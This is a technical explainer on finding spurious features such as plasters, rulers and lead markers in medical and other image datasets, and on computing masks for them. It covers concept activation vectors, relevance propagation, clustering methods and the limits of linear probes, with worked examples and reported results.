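# Locating spurious features in images and using the resulting masks as annotations

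## What a bias mask is and what it is for

A bias mask marks the pixels of an image that belong to a feature an image classifier should ignore. It assigns one to each of those pixels and zero to the rest. Image classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples to sort images into classes, and they can learn to use any feature that separates the classes in those examples, even an irrelevant one. Researchers use bias masks to train a classifier not to rely on such a feature, and then to measure how well the training worked.

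Skin cancer classifiers are a much-studied example. Many groups train them on the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports coloured plasters beside the lesion in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A network that detects plasters can correctly classify nearly half of the benign images without any information about the lesion.

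Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network, VGG16, on these images. They then pasted plasters beside malignant lesions in the test images, leaving out images in which the plaster would have covered part of the lesion. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it detects, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same spots with synthetic skin did not produce the large drops, so the plaster itself caused them, not the loss of whatever it covered. They also painted over the plasters in benign images. The predicted probability of cancer rose in 99.7% of these images, but only 21.1% crossed the threshold and became false alarms, so the network had evidently learned some real signs of a benign lesion as well.

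Papers disagree about what these objects are, though this makes no difference to the classifier. Nauta and colleagues call them colour calibration charts, and *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls them band-aids. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* calls them "large coloured marking disks" and reports that its own networks also used them as cues.

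A plaster is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Like rulers, ink marks and timestamps, it is also an *artefact*, a spurious feature introduced by the way people made or collected the images. *Shortcut learning* happens when a model learns to rely on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on the usual benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A rule based on plasters fits this definition. Plasters in an ordinary ISIC test set appear in the same class as in the training set, so the rule scores well until a plaster appears next to a cancer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces a shortcut in the model back to a spurious correlation in the data, though the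 data can contain the correlation without the model learning the shortcut.

### Activations, heatmaps and concept directions

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its *activations*, from the numbers the previous layer produced. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns. For a given image, the activations of one layer form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in that layer's activation space.

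An *attribution heatmap* shows how much each pixel contributes to a chosen output of the model, such as the score for "benign". If the plaster is highlighted, something is wrong. But the lesion may be highlighted too, and the heatmap doesn't distinguish between them, so a heatmap of the diagnosis is not yet a mask of the plaster.

To separate the plaster from the lesion, researchers need to describe "plaster" in terms of the network's activations, which a *concept activation vector* (CAV) does. They run images with and without plasters through the network up to a chosen layer, where each image's activations form a point. If that layer encodes plasters, the two groups of points will tend to lie in different regions of the activation space. The CAV is an arrow pointing from the plaster-free region towards the other. A new image's position along this arrow is its *bias score*, and a high score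 suggests that the image contains a plaster. Researchers can then compute a heatmap for the bias score instead of the diagnosis. This *concept heatmap* should highlight the plaster and leave the lesion dark.

### Three levels of annotation

People can supply information about spurious features at three levels of detail, and the cost rises steeply from one to the next.

- **A list of suspected features.** Someone writes it once for the whole dataset. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) contains such a list for skin lesions, with entries such as plaster, ruler, ink marker, fingernail, hairs and dark corner. The list does not identify the images that contain these things.
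- **A yes-or-no label per image.** An annotator goes through the images and records whether each one contains a plaster.
- **A mask per image.** An annotator outlines the plaster in every image that has one.

*What's the Point* (2015), a paper on segmenting images with less annotation time, estimates that a yes-or-no label takes about 1 second per class and outlining a single object takes 79 seconds. At those rates, labeling all 21,804 images in Nauta and colleagues' dataset for plasters would take about six hours. Outlining the plasters, assuming one per image that has any, would take nearly 200 hours. Rulers and ink marks would each need another pass through the images.

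Software has since made masks faster to draw. With help from the segmentation model that *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced, annotators needed 14 seconds per mask, which would cut the two hundred hours to about 35. The gain has been smaller for medical images. In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023), three doctors with ten years' experience worked only about 25% faster with the model's suggestions. Saving annotators' time is therefore now a fairly weak reason to compute masks for an object like a plaster, which anyone can recognise and outline. It is a stronger reason when the annotator has to be a specialist. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) consider image-by-image feedback too time-consuming for people such as doctors.

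A handwritten rule can sometimes replace the annotator. To mask plasters in skin images, Rieger and colleagues split each image into segments and kept those whose colour differed strongly from typical skin. This works because plasters are brightly coloured, and other artefacts would need their own rules. When Nauta and colleagues reused these masks, they found that some did not cover the whole plaster and had to enlarge them. In Koebler and colleagues' method, a domain expert describes each class in words, and a vision-language model (GPT-4o in their experiments) compares that description with the regions that drive the classifier's prediction. The regions the model labels irrelevant become the mask. One example is a hospital tag in the corner of a knee radiograph, which the classifier had learned to associate with the knee's condition.

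A mask is necessary for any method that operates on the pixels themselves. For example, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) is a training loss that penalises the model's sensitivity to pixels inside the mask. A mask is also needed to measure what share of a heatmap falls on the artefact. Masks also let researchers cut a plaster out of one photograph and paste it into another, or paint over it, and both of the tests by Nauta and colleagues depended on them. Other corrections don't need a mask. Koebler and colleagues point to several methods that rebalance the training data, or retrain only the last layer on balanced data, and some of these need only a yes-or-no label per image.

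### From suspect images to a finished mask

The procedure for computing masks runs as follows.

1. **Find suspect images.** Compute heatmaps for many images of one class and group similar ones together. An odd group may share a plaster, or it may show a rare but legitimate medical sign, and a person has to decide which.
2. **Model the feature.** Fit a CAV to the images that contain it. Rank the remaining images by bias score, inspect the top of the ranking for cases that the labels missed, correct the labels and fit the CAV again.
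3. **Compute a concept heatmap** for each image that contains the feature.
4. **Threshold it.** Pixels above a cutoff get a one and the others a zero. Some applications skip this step and use the heatmap directly as a graded *soft mask*.
5. **Check the mask** against a reference mask. An annotator may have drawn the reference, or researchers may have inserted the artefact themselves and so know exactly where it is.
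6. **Use the mask** to retrain the model, to test it, or both. If the model still relies on something spurious, start again.

What makes this attractive is that the person only ever answers yes-or-no questions about whole images, and the network's internals supply the outlines.

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) joined most of these steps into a repeating cycle with four phases: identify the spurious behaviour, label and locate the artefact, correct the model, and evaluate it again. Most correction methods at the time relied on labels or masks made by hand or with heuristics, and the framework was meant to automate this annotation. On ISIC images, the researchers ran the cycle three times over the same network, correcting first for skin markers, then for plasters, then for rulers. They also applied it to a network that estimates a child's age from hand radiographs, and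 found a shortcut that few people would have anticipated. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" on the plate to mark the side of the body. Because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks bigger next to a small child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's size. The researchers detected this by visualising individual concepts inside the network, but not by grouping the heatmaps, so the first phase can miss spurious behaviour if it relies on one technique.

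Two years later, in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) added the ranking and relabelling loop of step 2, scored the computed masks against known positions, and extended the tests to endoscopy images, chest radiographs and electrocardiograms. The ranking turned up images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The framework still needs domain experts to validate suspicious concepts, inspect the high-scoring images and decide what the model should unlearn. A mask requires the feature to occupy a definite place in the image, though the framework as a whole does not. A shift in brightness has no definite place, so the researchers corrected the model for it through the CAV, without a mask.

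### Where the feature is, and whether the model uses it

A mask shows where a feature is, but not whether the classifier's decision depends on it. The two are easy to confuse because the same heatmap techniques are used for both. A CAV requires only that a layer represents plasters. Later layers might not use that information, but the concept heatmap could still highlight the plaster because it explains the bias score, not the diagnosis.

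Whether a model uses a feature has to be tested separately. *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (Reimers, 2021) applied a statistical test to two skin-lesion classifiers and found that both used the coloured patches. The test did not require locating the patches in the image. *ICON decomposition* (2026) introduced a score for how much a model relies on a concept and checked it on networks trained to depend to increasing degrees on a microscope-like border inserted into ISIC images. The score rose with the dependence. For a timestamp that the networks had never learned, it stayed near zero, even in image sets where the timestamp and border had a correlation of up to 0.95.

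Pasting in a plaster and watching the prediction is the most direct test of the shortcut, but other effects can influence the result. Nauta and colleagues retrained their classifier on images from which they had removed every plaster, so it could not learn the shortcut. Its sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when plasters appeared beside malignant lesions. They suspect that the network is unreliable when it encounters an object it has never seen. If so, the same effect may explain part of the much larger drop in the original classifier, and not all of that drop should count as shortcut learning.

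A correction can also change a network's behaviour without much change in its heatmaps. In one of the 2023 experiments, Pahde and colleagues inserted text into some of the training images of one class, then fine-tuned the network to be insensitive to the text's direction in activation space. On test images that all carried the text, accuracy was 30.2% without the correction and 79.4% with it. The share of heatmap relevance on the text barely changed, from 63.9% to 65.6%, so someone who saw only the heatmaps would have concluded that the correction had failed.

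Even the location of an artefact can be ambiguous. Pahde and colleagues studied an inserted microscope border in 2025, a black surround with the lesion in a circle at the centre. They found that their models responded to the edge of the circle and not to the whole dark area. A person drawing the mask would have filled in the whole dark area, so the computed mask poorly matched the artefact as people see it, though it may have been a reasonably accurate record of what the network had detected.

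Some recent methods try to detect a shortcut and locate it at the same time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares the heatmaps of three models to produce a statistical test for a shortcut and a map of the regions that contribute to it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) produces separate maps of the shortcut's contribution and the real task's contribution. Across five datasets, including ISIC 2019, whether the two maps were distinct or entangled depended on the dataset and the model. Where they are entangled, a mask that covers the shortcut will also cover some of the evidence for the real task.

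## Finding the spurious feature inside the model

To fit a CAV for plasters, a researcher needs some images known to contain them. A researcher who does not yet suspect plasters has no such images and has to find the first ones by studying how the network behaves. Most methods for this examine explanations of the network's predictions, and a newer one examines its mistakes.

### Grouping images by their explanations

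Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is based on the assumption that a network reaches its answer differently when a spurious feature is present. It starts with a heatmap for every image of one class. The heatmaps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers and gives each neuron, and finally each pixel, a share of it, called its *relevance*. SpRAy then clusters the images by the pairwise differences between their heatmaps, and a person looks through any cluster that lies apart from the rest. The images come from a single class because the clusters might otherwise only reproduce the classes.

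SpRAy found, for example, a classifier that used photographers' watermarks to detect horses (Pahde et al., 2025). The method works best on features that appear in the same place across images. A ruler can lie anywhere, so two heatmaps that both highlight a ruler may share few bright pixels.

Clustering the relevances of an intermediate layer avoids this problem. Such a layer consists of channels, each of which detects one pattern at every position in the image. Researchers often call a channel a neuron, as does the rest of this section. For each image, they keep only each neuron's highest relevance across all positions. Two images with rulers in different corners can then have similar relevances.

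Pahde and colleagues compared the two versions using a ResNet50 network trained on ISIC data, with a microscope border inserted into some of the melanoma images. Clustering the heatmaps isolated the images with the border, but images with rulers were scattered across the whole plot. Clustering the relevances after the third of the network's four blocks isolated both groups. In a network trained on the original images, the second version also found plasters among ordinary moles, and reflections and ink marks among benign keratoses.

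Both versions can miss a very common artefact, because it does not produce outliers. In a set of electrocardiograms, the researchers added static noise to half of the recordings with one heart condition. These recordings formed a coherent cluster, but it did not look unusual because it made up half the data. A related method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), handled this case better. It describes the relevances as a mixture of typical patterns, including common ones, and one pattern covered exactly the recordings with added noise. On chest radiographs, however, PCX did not clearly separate the images with pacemakers, which had formed an obvious outlying cluster in SpRAy.

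### Inspecting neurons

Researchers can also start from individual neurons and work out what each one detects. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) restricts the backward pass of LRP to a single neuron, so the heatmap shows only the pixels that affect the prediction through that neuron. Researchers then pick the images in which the neuron was most relevant, darken everything outside the highlighted region and look at what remains. If the top images for a neuron all show plasters, those images can serve as the first labelled set.

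Pahde and colleagues found the lead letter "L" in the hand radiographs this way. SpRAy had missed it, and they do not explain why. If most of the radiographs contained a letter, the network may have used it throughout the dataset, leaving no unusual group for SpRAy to find.

A layer can have hundreds or thousands of neurons, too many to inspect one by one. In 2025 the group narrowed the search by comparing how relevant each neuron was across many images and plotting similar neurons close together. The plot for the melanoma network showed two outlying clusters, one of neurons that responded to rulers and one of neurons that responded to a bluish tint. The network also used the ruler neurons when predicting benign keratosis.

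A weakness of inspecting neurons is that a person has to recognise the feature in the pictures. The researchers brightened some of the chest radiographs of patients with an enlarged heart, but no outlying neurons appeared. Even the neurons most relevant to the brightened images had top images that were not obviously bright. SpRAy, by contrast, separated the brightened radiographs easily.

Between them, the methods found every artefact in the study, but the researchers knew which ones to look for because they had inserted some and read about others. A team auditing an unfamiliar dataset would not know when to stop searching.

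### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) derive candidate directions from a classifier's errors. They do not retrain the classifier, and they need only images with ordinary class labels. One of their test cases is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land, so a classifier can learn to judge the bird by its background.

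The method first breaks the network's activations into parts. For the class "waterbird", it takes all images that the classifier assigns to that class, cuts them into patches and records each patch's activations in the last layer before the output. It then looks for a small number of directions, here ten, whose weighted sums approximate all of these activations. The weights and the entries of each direction cannot be negative. One direction might stand for feathers and another for sea.

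The next step uses the misclassified images. For each one, the method calculates how its activations *a* would have to change to make the correct answer more likely, and moves them that way:

a′ = a − d · ∇L(a)

Here L is the classifier's loss on the image, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the activations, and d is the step size. The network's weights stay the same. The method then expresses both a and a′ in terms of the ten directions and identifies which of them switched on or off.

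A waterbird that the classifier took for a landbird still has a waterbird's beak and feathers. If the classifier relies on backgrounds, what the image lacks is water, and the correction should switch "sea" on. For a landbird mistaken for a waterbird, it should switch "sea" off. Each direction's score is the average of two rates: how often it switches on in the first kind of error and how often it switches off in the second, with changes the opposite way subtracted. (Vitry and colleagues call this a bias score, but it has nothing to do with the projection onto a CAV.)

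On Waterbirds, directions that scored above 0.55 reliably corresponded to backgrounds. Removing these directions from the activations raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 43.7%.

The results were less clear on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair correlates with gender. The high-scoring directions were only weakly related to gender, and the patches for one of them seemed to show the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so a method that works on small patches finds only local proxies for it. Removing these directions still raised the worst group's accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. The method also needs enough errors to study, and it has few when the available images contain the same correlation as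 the training data and the classifier gets nearly all of them right.

### Two ways to compute the direction

Once researchers have some images with the feature, they usually fit a CAV to one layer's activations for these images and for images without it. In their 2025 experiments, Pahde and colleagues kept each neuron's highest activation across all positions so that the CAV would not depend on where the feature appears in the image.

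The traditional method trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, most often a support vector machine (SVM). With t = +1 for images that contain the feature and t = −1 for the others, the SVM looks for a weight vector h and an offset b that minimise

average of max(0, 1 − t(h·a + b)) + λ‖h‖

The first term penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second keeps the weights small. The SVM-CAV is the vector h, which is perpendicular to the boundary.

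Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose an alternative, the Pattern-CAV. An SVM predicts the label from the activations. The Pattern-CAV reverses this and asks how well the label predicts the activation of each neuron:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

When the labels are 0 and 1, the Pattern-CAV is the mean activation of the images with the feature minus the mean activation of the images without it. If a share p of the images contains the feature, the covariance between activations and labels is p(1 − p) times this difference, and the variance of the labels is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance therefore leaves the difference.

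The two methods can give different directions because of *distractors*, which are variations in the activations unrelated to the feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and only the first responds to plasters. The mean activations are (0, 0) for images without plasters and (1, 0) for images with them, so the true plaster direction is (1, 0). Each neuron also varies randomly from image to image, independently of the other, with a variance of 0.5. A distractor, such as skin tone, moves both neurons up or down together and adds another 0.5 to each variance. Each neuron then has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5.

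The second neuron contains no information about plasters, but it does contain information about skin tone, which a classifier can use to cancel some of the noise in the first. For a score of the form a₁ + w·a₂, the two groups' means differ by 1 whatever the value of w, because the second neuron has the same mean in both. The variance within each group is 1 + w + w², which falls from 1 at w = 0 to a minimum of 0.75 at w = −0.5. The direction that best separates the groups is therefore (1, −0.5), about 27° away from the true one. With groups of equal size and normally distributed noise, it would classify 72% of images correctly, compared with 69% for the true direction, but its weights don't describe how a plaster changes the activations. The Pattern-CAV is (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0), which is the true direction.

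To test whether this happens in real networks, Pahde and colleagues found the true direction by measuring how inserting a feature into images changed the activations. The Pattern-CAV was closer to this direction than the SVM-CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets. As in the example, the SVM-CAV was better at separating images with the feature from those without it.

The scale of the activations also affects how well a classifier's weights match the true direction. If one neuron's activations become a thousand times larger, its component of the true direction grows by the same factor, but an unpenalised logistic regression gives it a weight a thousand times smaller. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduced but did not eliminate the SVM-CAV's error.

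Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for deciding whether an image contains a feature, and the Pattern-CAV for correcting a model, where the direction has to be accurate. Combining code from different papers also requires checking the sign, since the 2023 framework defines its CAV as pointing away from the artefact.

### Ranking images and refitting the direction

An image's bias score is the projection of its activations onto the CAV:

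s = h·a(x)

In the relabelling loop, a person inspects the highest-scoring images among those not yet labelled as containing the feature, and the researchers refit the CAV after each round until the labels stop changing. The person can find an image whose label is missing only if it ranks near the top.

The loop can reveal features that are easy to overlook. One image ranked near the top for skin markers had barely visible ink that the annotators had missed. In the controlled experiments, some high-scoring images without an inserted timestamp or microscope border already contained similar artefacts.

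The loop re-examines only images labelled as free of the feature, so it can correct cases where the feature was missed. An image wrongly labelled as containing the feature keeps that label unless someone checks the images with that label separately.

Pahde and colleagues also describe a version of the score that replaces activations with relevances for a particular class. This can help when a feature is spurious for one class and legitimate for another.

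They measured the quality of the ranking with *average precision*. For each image that really contains the feature, one calculates the share of images up to that point in the list that contain it, then averages these shares. A value of 1.00 means that all images with the feature come first. They compared SVM-CAVs with the best single neuron in the same layer, chosen on separate validation images. The table gives some results.

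| Feature | Network and layer | CAV | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | VGG16, Conv 7 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Ruler | VGG16, Conv 10 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Brightness | VGG16, Conv 10 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Pacemaker | VGG16, Conv 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Pacemaker | VGG16, Conv 10 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Pacemaker | ResNet50, Block 4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Timestamp | VGG16, Conv 13 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

Across six features and nine layers in three networks, the CAV had higher average precision than the best neuron in 50 of 54 comparisons, often by a large margin. For plasters at Conv 7, the seventh convolutional layer of VGG16, the CAV ranked essentially every plaster image ahead of all the others. The best neuron had an average precision of only 0.31, even though a random plaster image had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random image without one. Plasters are rare enough that a small share of the images without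 them can fill the top of the list with false alarms, which the annotator has to look through.

Occasionally, a single neuron outperformed the CAV. At block 4 of ResNet50, one neuron found pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the CAV. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of one for that neuron and zero for the rest, so the layer contained a better direction than the one the SVM found. A single neuron also beat the CAV for timestamps in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. The best few neurons are therefore worth checking before settling on a CAV.

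The choice of layer matters at least as much. The CAV for pacemakers was nearly useless at Conv 4 but good at Conv 10, and the best layer for finding images that contain the feature is not always the best for locating it within them. The figures for real artefacts may be slightly too low, because detecting a ruler that the annotators missed counts as a false alarm.

### When the direction stands for something else

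A CAV that ranks images almost perfectly may still not represent the feature. If plasters tend to appear with something else, such as a certain kind of skin or lighting, a direction for that would also rank plaster images at the top. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) argues that this is common. A *probe* is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, like the SVM behind a CAV.

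They worked with 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For horses, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They used these false positives as the "horse" examples for a second probe, which never saw a horse during training. In tests on real horses and the other objects, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

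The two probes for the same object also had similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and unrelated ones are usually close to 0. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object. Their experiment shows that high accuracy does not prove that a probe has learned the right feature, but it is weaker evidence of how much the probes rely on surroundings. The second probe is trained on images that the first scored highly, so it will tend to learn the same features, including ones that belong to the object itself. For example, the false positives for dogs appear to have included other animals, and a probe trained on them can learn about fur and legs.

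Two further tests measure the reliance on surroundings more directly. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. They also mapped which parts of an image raised a probe's score and found that only 16.1% of the positive contributions fell on the object. Probes for cars often responded to wheels and the road beneath them. Probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

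This is a serious problem for a bias mask because a concept heatmap explains the probe's score. If the score depends on the road, the mask will include the road. The damage could be worse in skin images. The plasters labelled in ISIC 2019 all appear beside ordinary moles. A probe trained to distinguish images with plasters from images of every class could learn partly what a mole looks like, and its mask would then cover some of the lesion. Training a classifier to ignore the masked pixels would discourage it from using evidence it needs. One precaution is to take both groups of the probe's training images from the same class, as Pahde and colleagues did in a two-dimensional simulation.

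Inspecting high-scoring images will not necessarily fix such a probe. If the probe has partly learned to detect moles, it will rank images with plasters beside moles at the top and images with plasters elsewhere further down, where nobody inspects them. Each round could then add more examples of the same correlation.

The Pattern-CAV does not solve this problem either. It is unaffected by distractors that vary independently of the label, but it includes anything that differs on average between the two groups. In the two-neuron example, suppose that something that usually appears with plasters raises the second neuron's mean by 0.5 in the plaster images. The Pattern-CAV then changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), which is about 27° off. With these particular numbers, the best-separating direction, which was off before, is now exactly (1, 0).

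Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested several remedies. The simplest is to subtract from the ordinary direction v the part it shares with the false-positive direction f, both scaled to length one:

v − (f·v) f

For cars, this subtraction made roads and vegetation less prominent in images generated to show what the direction represents. They judged the result by such images and did not report accuracy for it. The subtraction could also remove features that belong to the object.

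They measured the effect of *pooling*, which adds up each neuron's activations over all positions so that the probe cannot give extra weight to a particular corner. They also trained probes to match outlines of the objects and averaged those probes with ordinary ones.

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Positive contributions on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
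| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Pattern-CAV, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of ordinary and outline-trained, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Pooling helped a little on every measure and required no extra work. More training images also improved the ordinary probes, since additional examples without the usual surroundings reduce the classifier's reliance on them. The Pattern-CAV did not benefit in the same way because it depends on an average, and if 99 of 100 horses stand in a meadow, the one on a beach barely changes that average.

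Training on outlines gave the best results with random backgrounds, but it requires the masks that the procedure is meant to replace. It could still save work if outlines for a small sample were enough to produce masks for thousands of other images. The probes in these experiments used 50 images with each object, and even for the best probes, less than a quarter of the positive contributions fell on the object.

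## From a concept direction to a heatmap

A bias score is a single number for a whole image, so it can rank a photograph at the top without showing where the plaster is. To get a heatmap, researchers divide the score among the activations that produced it, then trace each activation's share back to the pixels.

### Dividing the score

The division is easy because the score is a sum. If a layer has the activations a₁ to aₘ and the direction has the entries h₁ to hₘ, then

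s = h·a = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + hₘaₘ

Each activation supplies one term of this sum, and that term is its relevance. For the whole layer at once, this gives

R = a ∘ h

where ∘ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Pahde and colleagues used this formula in their 2023 framework and kept it in 2025.

The rule that LRP applies everywhere else in the network leads to the same result. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, write its basic form as

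Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributes to neuron j in the next layer, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j, and Rⱼ is the relevance that j passes back. If we treat the bias score as one extra neuron on top of the chosen layer, its relevance is s. Activation i contributes hᵢaᵢ to it, and all the contributions add up to s, so activation i receives (hᵢaᵢ / s) · s = hᵢaᵢ. In effect, the researchers replace the layers above the chosen one with the CAV and explain the output of this shortened network.

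From the chosen layer, LRP propagates the relevance down to the pixels in the usual way. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 4 and a relevance of 3.2, an input that contributed 3 to the activation receives a relevance of 2.4, and an input that contributed 1 receives 0.8.

The basic rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, a neuron with a relevance of 1 would pass back 50 and −49. Practical versions of the rule reduce this instability, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator, and the choice of version changes the heatmap.

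If the CAV points away from the artefact, as in the 2023 framework, the artefact gets negative relevance, and anyone who keeps only positive values has to flip the CAV's sign first.

### One direction for every position

Each channel in a convolutional layer has a grid of activations, but a CAV fitted on pooled activations has only one entry per channel. To make a heatmap, researchers use the same entries at every position in the grid.

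For example, suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid and the direction is h = (0.8, −0.6). Activity in the first channel then counts as evidence for a plaster, and activity in the second counts against it.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 0.8 × channel 1 | −0.6 × channel 2 | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
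| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 4.0 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

The map is positive only at the bottom right, and its four values add up to the bias score of 0.4. Pooling by addition gives the same score, because the channel totals are 5 and 6, and 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4. With this pooling, the map divides the pooled CAV's score exactly among the four positions.

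The map's total no longer matches the pooled score used to rank the image if the pooling keeps each channel's maximum, as it did in the 2025 experiments of Pahde and colleagues. The maxima are 4 and 2, so the pooled score is 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.0, but the map still adds up to 0.4. Dividing the pooled score exactly would give relevance only to the positions where a channel reaches its maximum, so a ruler across the whole image might show up as a few dots. Repeating the direction at every position is more useful for a mask, despite the mismatch.

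### The offset, and a bright corner

A probe's full output, h·a + b, also includes its offset b. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues include the offset in their maps by spreading it evenly over the grid. For a grid of height H and width W, the value at each position is

φ = b / (HW) + Σ h_c z_c

where the sum runs over the channels c. If b is 2 in the example, each of the four positions gains 0.5. The map becomes −0.7 and 0.1 in the top row and −0.7 and 3.7 in the bottom row, and it adds up to 2.4, which is 0.4 + 2.

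The offset doesn't change which position scores highest, but it moves the zero point. The top right was slight evidence against a plaster and is now slight evidence for one. This changes the displayed map because the researchers drop negative values. Without the offset, every position in a map can have the same sign. An alternative is to subtract each activation's average before multiplying, but computing the averages requires a set of background images.

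The name *concept localisation maps* for these heatmaps dates back at least to *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020). Most versions multiply an input by the gradient of the concept score with respect to that input. At the layer where the CAV was fitted, this gradient is h, so the product is again a ∘ h.

Some "building" probes respond to an upper corner of the image, and it is unclear why. If they were detecting sky, the entire sky should light up in the maps, but only one spot does.

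Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect convolutional padding is the cause. Convolutional networks add a border, usually of zeros, around the input to a layer so that the filters fit at the edges. Activations near the border therefore differ from those in the interior, and a corner has zeros on two sides. This lets the network encode absolute position.

A probe trained without pooling can single out a corner through its own weights. With pooled probes, the bright corners were much reduced but did not disappear. A pooled probe applies the same weights at every position, so any bright corner in its map must come from the activations there. The researchers take the remaining bright corners as a sign that ResNet50 itself encodes position, though they did not test this explanation directly.

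The same problem could affect masks of timestamps, which often sit in a corner. If the corners of images with and without timestamps also differ in other ways, a probe may learn those differences along with the text. Computing the heatmap for images without timestamps can show whether the corner is still highlighted.

### Layer maps and pixel maps

A map computed this way has the same resolution as the layer's grid. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the map smooths it but adds no detail, and a ruler's tick marks are far too thin to appear in it. An activation can also depend on pixels well outside its cell, but the enlarged map always shows it over that cell.

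Several recent methods keep this resolution. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) uses a difference of means, which is equivalent to the Pattern-CAV. It averages this direction over all positions, computes the weighted sum of the channels and drops the negative values. In the 2 by 2 example, this would leave only the 3.2 at the bottom right.

They then rescale the map using the example images, so that the typical map strength is zero for images without the concept and one for images with it. This helps with plasters because stretching each map to its own maximum would highlight something in every image, including those without a plaster.

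*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) uses nearly the same map but automates the choice of examples. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as a yellow beak, and a segmentation model outlines them in the images. The direction for an attribute is the mean activation of its segments minus the mean activation of the other attributes' segments.

This search is poorly suited to artefacts. It keeps only concepts that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and overlap enough with the object. A plaster beside a lesion would probably fail the overlap test, and a language model asked to describe a mole may never propose one. A researcher could supply "plaster" by hand and relax the test, but only if they already knew about the plasters.

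*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) replaces the fixed direction with a small extra network that takes the classifier's pooled activations from several layers and learns to reproduce the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The concept score is the similarity between the extra network's output and CLIP's representation of a word, such as "hair". To locate the concept, the method weights each channel by the gradient of this score. Because the extra network is not linear, the weights can change from one image to the next, unlike the entries of a CAV.

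This gives one map per layer. To choose among them, the researchers remove the channels that matter most to the concept in each layer and keep the map from the layer where the concept score falls furthest. No one has to label images with the concept. However, the maps inherit CLIP's weaknesses. Kuroki and Yamasaki report that CLIP tends to favour prominent features over fine details, so faint ink marks could be difficult for it.

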